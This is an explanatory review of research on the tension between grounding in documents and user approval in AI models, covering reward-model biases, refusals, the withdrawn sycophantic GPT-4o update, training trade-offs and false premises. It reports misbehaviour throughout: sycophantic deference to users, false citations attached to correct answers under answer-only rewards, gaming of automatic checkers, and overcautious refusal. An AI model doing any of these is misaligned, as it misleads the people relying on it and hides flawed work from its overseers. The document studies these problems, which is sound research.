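Expertise is the most plausible of the three explanations, but nobody has tested it directly, because the public and the researchers never judged the same answers. Expertise would not protect against surface appeal in general, since the largest effect among ResearchQA's highly trained annotators was a preference for long answers. A proper test would show both groups the same answers, with citations added or removed at random.

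Model judges differ from both groups. Hou and colleagues had four open-weight models judge the same pairs without access to the sources, and none significantly penalised mismatched references. When the researchers altered the reference lists, all four models reacted to scrambled titles. Wrong past years counted against an answer more than impossible future years did, and swapping web addresses between references made little difference. The models were sensitive to how a reference looked, which is a weak guide to whether it supports the claim it is cited for.

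### How reward models treat doubt

A reward model can distort the votes it learns from. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested how five reward models score doubt. They took questions on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics and put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. A reward model that can do the task should rank the answers like this:

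$$r(\text{right})\ \ge\ r(\text{right, hedged})\ \ge\ r(\text{wrong, hedged})\ \ge\ r(\text{wrong}).$$

A needless hedge should therefore lower a right answer's score slightly, but never below a wrong answer's. Yet the reward models' accuracy at picking the right answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer included the hedge. In the warranty example, this is like scoring the wrong answer, "The battery has 24 months of cover", above the right one, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it's 12 months". All five models also preferred unhedged wrong answers to hedged wrong answers.

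An assistant trained on a reward like this scores higher when it leaves out the hedge, whether its answer is right or wrong, so the reward gives it no information about when doubt is appropriate.

Fein and colleagues found that this bias has a fairly simple form inside the reward models. They calculated the average difference between the models' internal states for hedged and unhedged answers, and removed that direction from the internal states before the models computed their scores. This reduced the penalty for hedging. The models then favoured hedged answers mainly on questions they themselves got wrong, where hedging is appropriate.

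Agreement with the user was harder to correct. Reward models still favored a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model, on questions they could otherwise answer. Removing a direction for agreement also made the models less likely to favor users' correct suggestions. This is consistent with the view that deference to users and proper use of evidence share some mechanisms.

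These tests only partly apply to grounding, because the questions came without documents and the hedge was a stock phrase that told the reader nothing. A sentence like "The warranty doesn't mention water damage" tells a customer something definite, so a reward model might score it higher than the stock phrase.

### Where reward models depart from people

Fein and colleagues did not ask people to judge the same hedged answers, so their study can't show whether the penalty reflects human taste. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model judgments of five other features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. A language model rewrote answers to strengthen one feature while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models and three general-purpose model judges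 also scored the pairs.

Across the five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and winning was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. "Exaggeration" is only partly accurate, since on average people slightly disliked what the reward model favored. The choices of the models as a group differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. Some of that disagreement is probably noise in the human verdicts, since only three people judged each pair.

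The averages hide large differences between features:

- **Lists.** Reward models picked the version with a list about 90% of the time, and people largely agreed with them.
- **Jargon and vagueness.** Reward models went against the human majority more than half the time.
- **Sycophancy.** Reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, though often on different pairs. The general-purpose judges chose it 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

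Reward models can learn to favour a feature that people don't favour for its own sake, such as jargon. In these models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time. Jargon in ordinary answers may come with other qualities, such as expert detail. When rewriting isolated the jargon, people no longer favoured it, but the reward models still did. The models had apparently learned to reward the jargon itself instead of whatever came with it.

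Developers who try to fix such errors can end up reversing them. Fein and colleagues gave reward models a correct solution to a school mathematics problem, first in about 170 words and then padded to about 480. An older reward model scored the padded version higher. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, penalised the padding so heavily that they more often chose a short wrong answer over the padded correct one.

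These results support the view that faults in data and rewards cause part of the problem. They don't rule out people's preferences as another cause, because the reward models roughly matched the human rate on flattery, and optimisation can magnify even an accurately learned preference.

### A wrong answer or no answer

When people vote between two answers, the choice is rarely just between an unsupported answer and no answer, which is the comparison that matters most for grounding. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested this comparison with 599 people in the United States. Each participant read 18 answers to questions about topics such as health, law and finance. Some answers were true, some deliberately false, and in four of the five groups some were refusals. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and rated the accuracy of the true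 and false answers on the same scale.

In a study by Nahar and colleagues, true answers satisfied participants most, followed by false answers and then refusals. True answers scored about 0.75 points higher than false ones, and definite answers of either kind scored about 1.9 points higher than refusals. The researchers stress that participants preferred false answers to refusals even though participants rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones.

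This does not show that people want answers they know to be false. The average accuracy rating was 3.5, and the gap between true and false answers was about 0.8, which puts the false ones at roughly 3.1, near the middle of the scale. Many participants probably thought they were at least partly right.

The refusals were also unusually unhelpful. Every question had a known answer, so to participants each refusal was a failure to provide it. Some participants were told only that the system couldn't answer. Others were also given a reason, either that it had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted. When only two of the 18 replies were refusals, adding a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When there were four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not significant. No group saw a refusal that suggested a useful next step, such as asking the manufacturer.

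Although people were less satisfied with replies that refused to answer, groups that had met refusals rated the system at the end of the session about as highly as the group that had met none. The exception was people with a strong need for definite answers, who preferred the system that never refused and were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. Preference training usually compares individual answers, so it would reflect the dislike of each refusal but not the fact that refusals didn't lower most people's opinion of the assistant.

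However, participants did not trust the system more when it sometimes declined to answer. They rated its definite answers no more accurate, so they apparently didn't take the refusals as a sign that it was more selective.

### What confident advice does to its reader

An unsupported answer can also change how sure the reader feels. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone was asked six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some had access to AI advice. The researchers picked questions that their model almost always got wrong, so relying on it was not a sensible way to save effort.

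The table shows the share of questions on which participants declined to answer. In the conditions with money at stake, they earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining.

| Experiment | No stakes, without AI | No stakes, with AI | Stakes, without AI | Stakes, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live advice on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
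| 1b: recorded advice on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: participants also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminder of the stakes at each question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice appeared automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Without money at stake, people who had no AI advice answered 27.5% of the questions correctly. Those with advice answered more questions but got only 9.2% right, so the advice must have replaced some right answers as well as filling in blanks. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

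Raising the stakes helped a little. Participants asked for advice less often, and accuracy in the AI groups rose from 7–11% to 14–17%, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. Because the advice was nearly always wrong by design, the experiments don't show how people would behave with a generally reliable assistant, whose answers are often reasonable to accept.

Marcoccia and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they liked the advice, but their findings weaken a common defence of approval as a measure, that a user who is confident in an answer has some grounds for it. In their study, the wrong answer itself produced the confidence. Stakes matter too, because a person who rates answers on a website or for pay usually loses nothing if the chosen answer is false, whereas the customer with the wet phone may have to pay for a repair.

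### Approval and benefit

An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, had done well on measures of approval and reached users by April 25, 2025. OpenAI began to roll it back three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company wrote that the model had flattered users and had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

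OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In its early assessment, this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

Before release, the model scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive results and later called that the wrong decision.

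The account doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes, so it can't show how much of the sycophancy came from users' approval. It also concerns flattery and emotional validation more than the use of documents. But it shows that a developer can measure approval correctly and still release a model that it soon judges bad for its users. The company explained in an earlier post that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

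*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether a rating expresses a settled preference at all. It draws on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions they didn't hold, or formed opinions on the spot from the wording of the question. Ratings of AI answers show similar instability. One person scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help disabling a reactor's safety systems at 100 for harmfulness in one wording and 0 in another.

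Such inconsistency did not average out in a dataset of harm ratings. The less consistent raters scored requests about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent ones did, and removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they remained among raters who passed attention checks. They leave open whether filtering out such ratings would produce a better reward model.

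The argument is strongest for judgements of value and weaker for grounding. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and most people would consistently prefer a plain statement that the warranty doesn't mention water damage to an irrelevant sentence about the battery. Individual votes still depend on the voter. Three experts rejudged 100 of the Search Arena comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the original user 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

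Raters may also mean different things by "helpful". One may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for something to act on. Someone who values support might choose the confident yes about water damage every time, and that preference would count as reliable in a consistency test.

Even a stable preference can be a poor guide to what serves the person who has it. The customer may always prefer to hear yes, because she wants her phone to be covered for water damage. But the assistant can't change her cover by saying yes, and if the answer is wrong, she won't find out until she files a claim, long after she has rated it.

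## What training for one aim costs the other

The most direct way to measure an alignment tax is to train a model for one aim and score it on both aims before and after. Wu and colleagues ran the first such test in 2024, training for the two aims in both orders. Their models are now far behind the best ones, but later studies have rarely scored both aims as plainly.

### Training in both orders

The first experiment started with LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters trained only to predict text. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned it to answer questions and write summaries from supplied passages, then fine-tuned it again on about 257,000 general instructions and conversations. In the second experiment, they reversed the order. They started with Vicuna-7B, a chat model its developers had made by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on ChatGPT conversations, and then fine-tuned it on the passage tasks.

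These experiments all used supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They show the effect of data that teach a model to act as an assistant, but don't directly test training on people's preferences.

GPT-4 rated the answers to 300 open-ended requests, and the researchers converted its ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. They scored faithfulness separately, on tasks that gave the model a passage. In extractive tasks the model copies a phrase from the passage, and in abstractive tasks it writes its own sentence or summary. Every passage prompt told the model not to add information, so getting better at following instructions should, if anything, have made it more faithful.

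Training LLaMA-7B on the instruction data raised its instruction-following score from 0.30 to 0.74 but cut its faithfulness on abstractive tasks from 0.82 to 0.55. Faithfulness fell much less on extractive tasks. The overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers fell only from 0.34 to 0.32, so an ordinary quality score would have missed most of this loss of faithfulness.

One test passage explained how to draw a spider's web. After the passage training, the model gave two of the steps. After training on the instruction data, it gave no steps and called the text an easy tutorial and a great way to practise drawing.

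In the other order, with instruction tuning first, training on the passage tasks cut Vicuna's instruction-following score from 0.79 to 0.49. Asked for a sentence describing a baby duck, the original Vicuna wrote about a fluffy creature waddling around with its mother. The retrained model gave an accurate but dictionary-like description of a young duck without its full adult plumage.

### How much of the loss is length

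The two kinds of data differ greatly in length, and a longer answer has more room for unsupported claims. Wu and colleagues therefore divided the first model's answers into those no longer than the reference answer and those more than 100 tokens longer. Faithfulness fell substantially in both groups, but further in the longer one, so length explains only part of the loss.

For Vicuna, the concern was the opposite, that GPT-4 was marking down the retrained model for its shorter answers. The instruction-following score fell by 36.8% on a random sample of requests, but by 22.0% on requests where the retrained model's answer was close in length to the original model's. Length might therefore account for about two fifths of the loss, if the two sets of requests are otherwise similar. They may not be, because requests that need only a short answer are more likely to be in the second set.

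Shorter answers can also hide a loss of grounding. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta to decide whether posts break a written policy. When the models were rewarded only for the right verdict, their explanations shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50, and the measured rate of factual errors fell. The researchers concluded that grounding in the policy had not improved, because the models were just making fewer statements that a checker could fault.

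If an explanation with 20 claims, three of them unsupported, is cut to four claims, one of them unsupported, it contains fewer unsupported claims, but the share of claims that are supported falls from 85% to 75%.

### Mixing the data, and RESET

The simplest remedy is to train on both kinds of data at once. When Wu and colleagues did this with Vicuna, it scored 0.75 on instruction following, compared with 0.49 after training on passage tasks alone. Its faithfulness on abstractive tasks was almost unchanged, at 0.80 compared with 0.82. Mixing the data therefore recovered most of the lost instruction following, which suggests that much of the original trade-off came from training on one kind of data at a time.

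Their own method, RESET, takes the mixed model and retrains it on its best answers:

1. The model writes several answers to each training prompt, with different settings for how random its word choices are.
2. Automatic judges score each answer as $s_{\text{task}}+2s_{\text{aim}}$. Here $s_{\text{task}}$ measures agreement with the reference answer. For an open-ended request, $s_{\text{aim}}$ is the instruction-following rating, and for a passage task it is the faithfulness score.
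3. The researchers keep the top answer to each prompt and fine-tune the model on the collection.

A second version, RESET-S, drew twice as many answers per prompt and used ChatGPT instead of GPT-4 to rate instruction following.

| Training added to Vicuna-7B | Instruction following | Faithfulness, abstractive | Faithfulness, extractive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Passage tasks only | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
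| Mixed data | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Mixed data, then RESET (8,000 examples) | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Mixed data, then RESET-S (2,000 examples) | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Vicuna's very low starting scores for faithfulness are partly an artefact, because it had never seen the prompt format.

Wu and colleagues present RESET-S as evidence that quality matters more than quantity. They describe its training set as three-fold smaller, but it is four-fold smaller, with 2,000 examples instead of 8,000. RESET-S also differs from plain RESET in the number of sampled answers and the judge, so the result doesn't show which change helped. Its lead over plain RESET may also be smaller than it looks, because plain RESET's scores on the three abstractive datasets average 0.88, not the 0.85 in the overall column.

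The larger uncertainty is in the judging, because the same kind of automatic checker chose the training answers and graded the finished model. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning what the checker accepts. Faithfulness also rose from 0.80 to 0.95 on a set of summaries kept out of training, which counts against simple memorisation of the training tasks, but the same checker graded those summaries too. No people rated the answers. Both starting models had 7 billion parameters and date from 2023, so the experiment can't show whether the same trade-off would appear in a larger or better-trained model.

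Wu and colleagues measured whether one model can do two jobs, but not whether a single answer can serve both aims, as it must for the customer who hopes that her warranty covers water damage. The open-ended requests came without documents, and nobody scored the passage answers for how much a user would like them.

### Grounding data on newer models

*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) offers an explanation for the first half of Wu and colleagues' result, drawing on a theoretical analysis by Goyal and colleagues, who found that ordinary instruction tuning weakens a model's reliance on supplied text. Many instruction examples can be answered without that text. As training goes on, these examples come to dominate the gradient, so training does less to reinforce use of the text. Fine-tuning on instructions that require strict adherence to a given set of claims kept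 grounding strong, which again suggests that the training data is responsible for the loss.

*Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) tests a similar idea on Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary instruction tuning is SFT on an instruction $i$ and a response $r$. The new method puts a relevant text $c$ in front of the response and minimises

$$-\sum_{t\in r}\log P_\theta\big(t\mid i,\,c,\,r_{<t}\big).$$

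The training objective sums over only the tokens of the response. The model has to use the text it is given but isn't trained to predict it, so training does little to make the model memorise it.

Across 11 sets of questions with the relevant text supplied, this training scored an average of 5.5 points higher than ordinary instruction tuning on the same amount of data. The gain was larger where the text contradicted what the model had learned earlier. On one such set, Llama 3.1 went from 60.7% to 72.3%. The two kinds of training scored about the same across eight general benchmarks, at 68.4 and 68.2. Those benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions about science and common sense, so they would detect a loss of knowledge or reasoning but not of the qualities that make people prefer an answer.

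In an earlier study, *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used preference training for grounding. They altered facts in passages and paired answers that followed the altered passages with answers that stuck to the truth. In one example, the passages describe the English footballer Bobby Moore as American and Željko Komšić as the leader of the United States. When asked who heads the state of which Moore is a citizen, the model should prefer "Željko Komšić" to "Charles III". DPO on such pairs raised the share of answers that followed a passage with one altered fact from 24.0% to 74.3% for Qwen2-7B, and from 61.5% to 92.3% for Llama-2-7B. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the preferred answers alone raised its share only to 24.8%.

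Bi and colleagues checked for side effects with TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions that supplies no documents. Two of the four models hardly changed, and the largest drop on any of the three scores was 2.2 points. The researchers concluded that the training did not harm the models' other abilities, but this test is a narrow basis for that conclusion. The method also trains a model to accept passages even when they are false, which is useful to a company that trusts its own manuals but risky for an assistant that reads whatever a search returns.

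*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) is the closest thing to a replication on more recent models, though only a partial one. It compares instruction-tuned Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with their base versions, using prompts that contradict what the models had learned. The base models generally followed the prompt at least as often as the tuned ones, which fits Wu and colleagues' first experiment. The exception was the smallest Llama models, where the version that followed the prompt more often depended on how the prompt expressed the contradicting belief. But the developers of these models combined many kinds of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of instruction data. Also, a model that resists a false statement in its prompt may be doing the right thing.

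### When only the right answer earns a reward

Recent training for reasoning adds a different pressure, because the reward often depends only on the final answer, not on the steps the model writes out. Suppose a model recalls that phone batteries are usually covered for 12 months. It answers "12 months" and cites a page of the warranty that is about screens. The answer is correct, so the model receives the full reward despite the false citation.

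Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, measured this in medical questions. Their model, built on Qwen2.5-7B, runs its own searches and then writes a list of claims with citations before it answers. They compared three stages of training on the same base model:

| Training | Accuracy | Claims with no citation, or one that doesn't support them |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on faithful examples | 69.6% | 16.5% |
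| Then a reward for correct answers | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Then, instead, a reward that also requires support | 75.1% | 4.7% |

As an example of the danger, the paper describes a model that rightly recommends a heart drug but says it reduces events by 38%, when the trial found 14%. A doctor who trusted that figure might monitor the patient less closely. Under the answer-only reward, unsupported claims nearly doubled, but a developer who tracked only the average of five quality ratings, including correctness and relevance, would have seen an improvement from 3.42 to 3.65 out of 5.

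The third reward gives credit for a correct answer only if every claim in it passes a check against the sources cited for that claim. Accuracy didn't fall under this reward, so the model could answer correctly without inventing support.

Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, count a reasoning step as faithful if the supplied text supports it or if it follows logically from the text. In their human-labelled test set, 49.5% of the reasoning chains with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer. They picked hard cases on which model judges disagreed, so that figure doesn't describe everyday use. It does show that checking only the final answer can miss many unfaithful steps.

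They then trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GRPO, first with a reward for the answer and then with an added reward for faithful steps. Two model judges scored the share of faithful steps:

| Model size | Before training | Answer reward only | Answer and step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 67.7 / 68.2 | 63.6 / 64.8 | 74.6 / 74.1 |
| 4 billion | 77.3 / 74.3 | 77.7 / 75.6 | 78.7 / 76.2 |
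| 8 billion | 78.3 / 78.4 | 76.1 / 77.5 | 79.1 / 79.8 |

The answer-only reward clearly hurt the smallest model, slightly hurt the largest and did not harm the middle one. These results are too uneven to show that training for accuracy generally reduces faithfulness. The step reward had a more consistent effect, producing the best faithfulness and task scores at all three sizes. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) also finds the problem most severe in small reasoning models. It reports more unfaithful content in their reasoning than in their answers, even when they are given the evidence.

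An earlier and broader study, *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025), compared released models with and without heavy training for reasoning. Its results show that such training can come with more hallucination, but does not always. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, answered 45.2% of TruthfulQA questions truthfully, compared with 53.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and distinguished correct answers from invented ones with 51.8% accuracy, compared with 70.6%. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1 beat GPT-4o on all three of the study's tests. Several of the worst performers were small models trained to imitate R1's reasoning, without reinforcement learning of their own. The tests measured factuality more than grounding.

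Li and Ng trace the problem to rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right with probability $p$, and $g$ is the gradient that makes the right answer more likely, the average update is $p\,g$ and its variance is about $p(1-p)\lVert g\rVert^2$. The typical spread of the updates, relative to their average, is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

When the chance of earning the reward is $p=0.5$, the spread of the rewards equals their average. At $p=0.01$ the spread is about ten times the average, so learning is erratic. A model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so training doesn't push it away from that answer. This helps to explain confident wrong answers on hard questions. It is less helpful in explaining Chen, Zhang and Cai's finding, where the answers improved and only the support for them got worse. A simpler explanation for that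 finding is that the reward didn't depend on the support.

Reasoning itself doesn't seem to make summaries less faithful. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025), GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, wrote the most faithful summaries of any method tested. Across all the methods, though, summaries closer to the human-written references tended to be less faithful (correlation −0.685). Most of the methods were different ways of prompting, so the result is more about how people use models than how they train them.

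### A direct test of whether faithfulness costs accuracy

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked the opposite question in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*. They gave Qwen2.5 models a fixed set of passages, some relevant and some distracting, with questions that required facts from more than one passage. The reward was based on the format, the answer and, where the format listed sources, the choice of sources. It also included a model judge's checks on whether the reasoning was consistent and supported.

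At 7 billion parameters, accuracy and faithfulness both rose in all 12 combinations of four answer formats and three datasets, accuracy by 2.5 to 20.4 points and faithfulness by 1.2 to 25.4. Most of this came from reinforcement learning in general. Adding the judge's checks raised accuracy by an average of 1.75 points and faithfulness by 1.89. Those gains are small, but the question is whether a reward for faithfulness lowers accuracy, and it didn't in any combination.

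The same experiment complicates the case against answer-only rewards. Two of the four formats had no separate list of sources, so without the judge the reward covered only the format and the answer. Faithfulness still rose in five of the six combinations that used these formats without the judge, by as much as 14.1 points, and fell by 0.8 in the sixth.

The different starting models may explain the contrast with the medical study. Chen, Zhang and Cai began with a model that had already learned from examples filtered for faithfulness, so further training could make it less faithful. Liu, Zhang and colleagues began with a general model that was often inconsistent in the required format, so almost any practice could improve it. A medical model can also answer many exam questions from memory, whereas questions that combine facts from several passages are harder to answer without reading them.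 No study has varied these conditions one at a time.

The result has limits. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, could not handle the full format and scored close to zero before and after training. The same model served as judge in both training and evaluation, although it agreed with human annotators on 93% of checks in a sample of 500 answers. The study also measured accuracy, which is only part of what makes an answer helpful.

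### The costs that persist

When developers mix the data, models lose little of their general instruction following. The mixed Vicuna models scored within 0.04 of the original, and RESET-S within 0.02, a gap too small to mean much on 300 requests. Wu and colleagues controlled for length only in the models trained for one aim at a time, so nobody knows what the remaining gap would be at equal length.

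A weaker memory is harder to avoid. The models in *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* did better than ordinary models when the prompt included a text, but about the same or worse when it didn't. The researchers think that constant access to the relevant text led the models to forget some of what they knew. Also training the models to predict the text improved their recall but weakened their grounding. The researchers suggest switching between two versions of a model, depending on whether there is a document to read. A weaker memory would probably be less of a problem for a warranty help desk than for a general assistant.

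Training for faithfulness can also make a model too cautious. According to *FaithRL* (2026), some existing methods raise refusal rates and weaken reasoning. Its own method rewards faithful steps. On mathematics tests outside its training data, this method raised accuracy by more than 10.8 points and cut hallucination by 8.4. These results suggest that excessive caution comes from particular rewards rather than from faithfulness training in general.

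Mixing data does not by itself fix a reward that ignores whether the sources support the answer. If the reward scores only correctness, a model can train on any number of documents and still learn to attach false citations to correct answers. The medical study and GRACE addressed this by scoring the support as well, and in both cases accuracy held or improved.

No one has yet measured how much grounding training lowers people's approval of a model's answers. These experiments score open-ended chat, multiple-choice tests or correct answers, and people usually like a correct, well-supported answer. None of the experiments took questions where the user hoped for something the document doesn't support and had people compare the model's answers from before and after grounding training.

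## What a model does when the user and the documents disagree

A customer can contradict a document by stating a false belief, asking a question with a false premise, or disputing a correct answer. As before, the warranty covers the battery for 12 months and contains nothing about water damage.

| Case | What the customer writes | What the warranty supports |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | "I think the battery has 24 months of cover. Is that right?" | No, it has 12 months |
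| False premise | "How long do I have to claim under the water-damage clause?" | There is no such clause |
| Pushback | "Are you sure? I thought it was 24 months." (after the answer "12 months") | It is still 12 months |

A false premise is the easiest kind of disagreement to miss, because the customer asks what a clause says, not whether it exists. Any direct answer, such as "30 days", implies that the clause exists. When a customer disputes the 12 months stated in the warranty, the assistant should keep to that figure if she only repeats herself, but not if she pastes in a newer warranty with 24 months of cover.

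OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for such cases. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, stated that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. The assistant could acknowledge why someone held a view, but should not change its position just to agree. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be tactful while staying fully honest, even when the truth is unwelcome, and to judge documents and search results by their reliability instead of accepting them automatically. Under either set of rules, an assistant should politely tell the customer that the battery is covered for 12 months, and should revise that answer if she supplies the newer warranty. Neither company specifies how much weight to give a user's word, such as a customer's report that the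 shop promised her 24 months.

### Stated beliefs and pushback

Researchers first explained models' deference to users as approval-seeking. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how users sway models' answers, reviews the early evidence. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that sycophancy grew with model size and with RLHF. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it across the commercial assistants of the time and traced it partly to people's preference for answers that agree with them. This explanation also fits the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

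Later experiments separated the user's disagreement from the information that comes with it. "I think you're wrong" expresses only disagreement, while "I think it's 24 months" also proposes an answer. *Not One Belief* tested each separately and found that, for short factual answers, the proposed answer accounted for almost all of the persuasive effect. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that a bare "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of models' answers, while an explicit false claim changed 15–34%.

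A model may also give way because it was unsure to begin with. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured this by asking a model the same multiple-choice question 50 or 100 times. If it picks option $a$ in a share $p(a)$ of the samples, its uncertainty is

$$H=-\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a).$$

The uncertainty score is 0 when every sample gives the same option and 1 when the samples split evenly between two. The researchers then had a user suggest a new, wrong option. On economics questions, GPT-5.4 switched to it 5.5% of the time when its samples had all agreed and 21.9% when they hadn't. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 7.0% and 77.2%. On medical diagnosis, GPT-5.4's uncertainty made almost no difference. It switched 16.6% of the time when its samples had agreed and 18.1% when they hadn't.

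A test that counts every switch as sycophancy therefore doesn't separate deference from ordinary doubt. But doubt doesn't explain every switch, because the seven models still switched on 10–29% of questions, depending on the subject, when their samples had been unanimous. Unanimous samples show only that a model is consistent, since it can give the same wrong answer 100 times.

Models can also respond to a user's false belief by changing a correct answer to "uncertain". Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, asked Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao models 12,165 yes-or-no questions drawn from Chinese web searches, and allowed "uncertain" as an answer. When the user stated a false belief, DeepSeek without reasoning switched to the user's answer on 12.1% of the questions it had got right, and to "uncertain" on a further 18.4%.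 With reasoning, all three models changed correct answers to "uncertain" less often. But when they had first answered "uncertain", they adopted the user's false answer more often, in Qwen's case 56.1% of the time.

These questions came without documents, so they test how well a model holds on to what it already knows. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a document to the prompt doesn't always help. The study used 770 claims from US government climate assessments, which rate confidence in each claim as very high, high, medium or low. Nineteen open models with up to 32 billion parameters had to choose the right rating while a user argued for a wrong one. The table shows accuracy when the user cited the opinion of other researchers.

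| Material in the prompt | Mistral-7B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 4.3% | 26.9% | 28.3% |
| Plus the evidence for it | 38.1% | 16.6% | 24.0% |
| Plus gaps in the research | 35.8% | 11.7% | 19.4% |
| Plus an account of the authors' confidence | 58.6% | 47.3% | 49.6% |

The evidence made Mistral much more resistant but made Gemma and Llama less resistant, and describing research gaps lowered accuracy further. Koneru and colleagues suggest that an admission of uncertainty, presented alone, makes it easier for the model to reinterpret the evidence in the user's favour. A warranty that mentioned "some regional variation" might similarly make a model more likely to accept a customer's claim of 24 months.

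The last row is the most worrying because that text describes the authors' confidence in the same standard terms as the answer options, and the models still got about half the ratings wrong. However, the user's message ended by telling the model to rate the claim accordingly, so some models may have been following that instruction rather than accepting the user's belief.

### Questions that take a falsehood for granted

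In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues tested commercial chatbots with web search on questions about same-day BBC stories (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). Four leading models got 88–96% of ordinary questions about North American news right. The researchers then planted a small falsehood in each question. For example, one story reported the Center for Progressive Reform's estimate that the White House had begun or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question asked for the Heritage Foundation's figure instead. The options included "53%", but the correct choice was "Insufficient information to answer".

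| Model | Chose the correct option | Flagged or corrected the falsehood | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 55% | 80% | 20% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% | 64% |

Suzgun and colleagues describe the rates in the last column for Gemini and GPT-5 as the share of false premises the models accepted, which may overstate how often they did so. Grok chose the correct option on at least 11 of its 100 questions without flagging the falsehood, so a model that doesn't flag a false premise hasn't always accepted it. On at least 32 questions, Claude noticed the falsehood in its reasoning but still chose a wrong option. In conversation it might have told the user about the error, which would have been far more useful than its score suggests.

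The researchers call the underlying failure sycophancy at the level of retrieval. A false premise can mislead an assistant both when it searches and when it writes the answer. Asked about the deadline for claims under the water-damage clause, an assistant that accepts that the clause exists may search for "water damage warranty claim deadline", and the results will probably include other companies' warranties that do have such a clause. The assistant can then cite real deadlines from those warranties. The reply could be faithful to the retrieved pages and still be useless to the customer, because those pages describe a different phone. A search for "does this warranty cover water damage?" would have been more likely to expose the mistake.

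This explanation is plausible, but the experiment altered the questions and not the search queries, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a badly framed search. It also used only 100 English-language questions per model, with falsehoods designed to be hard to notice, so real users' mistakes may be easier to catch.

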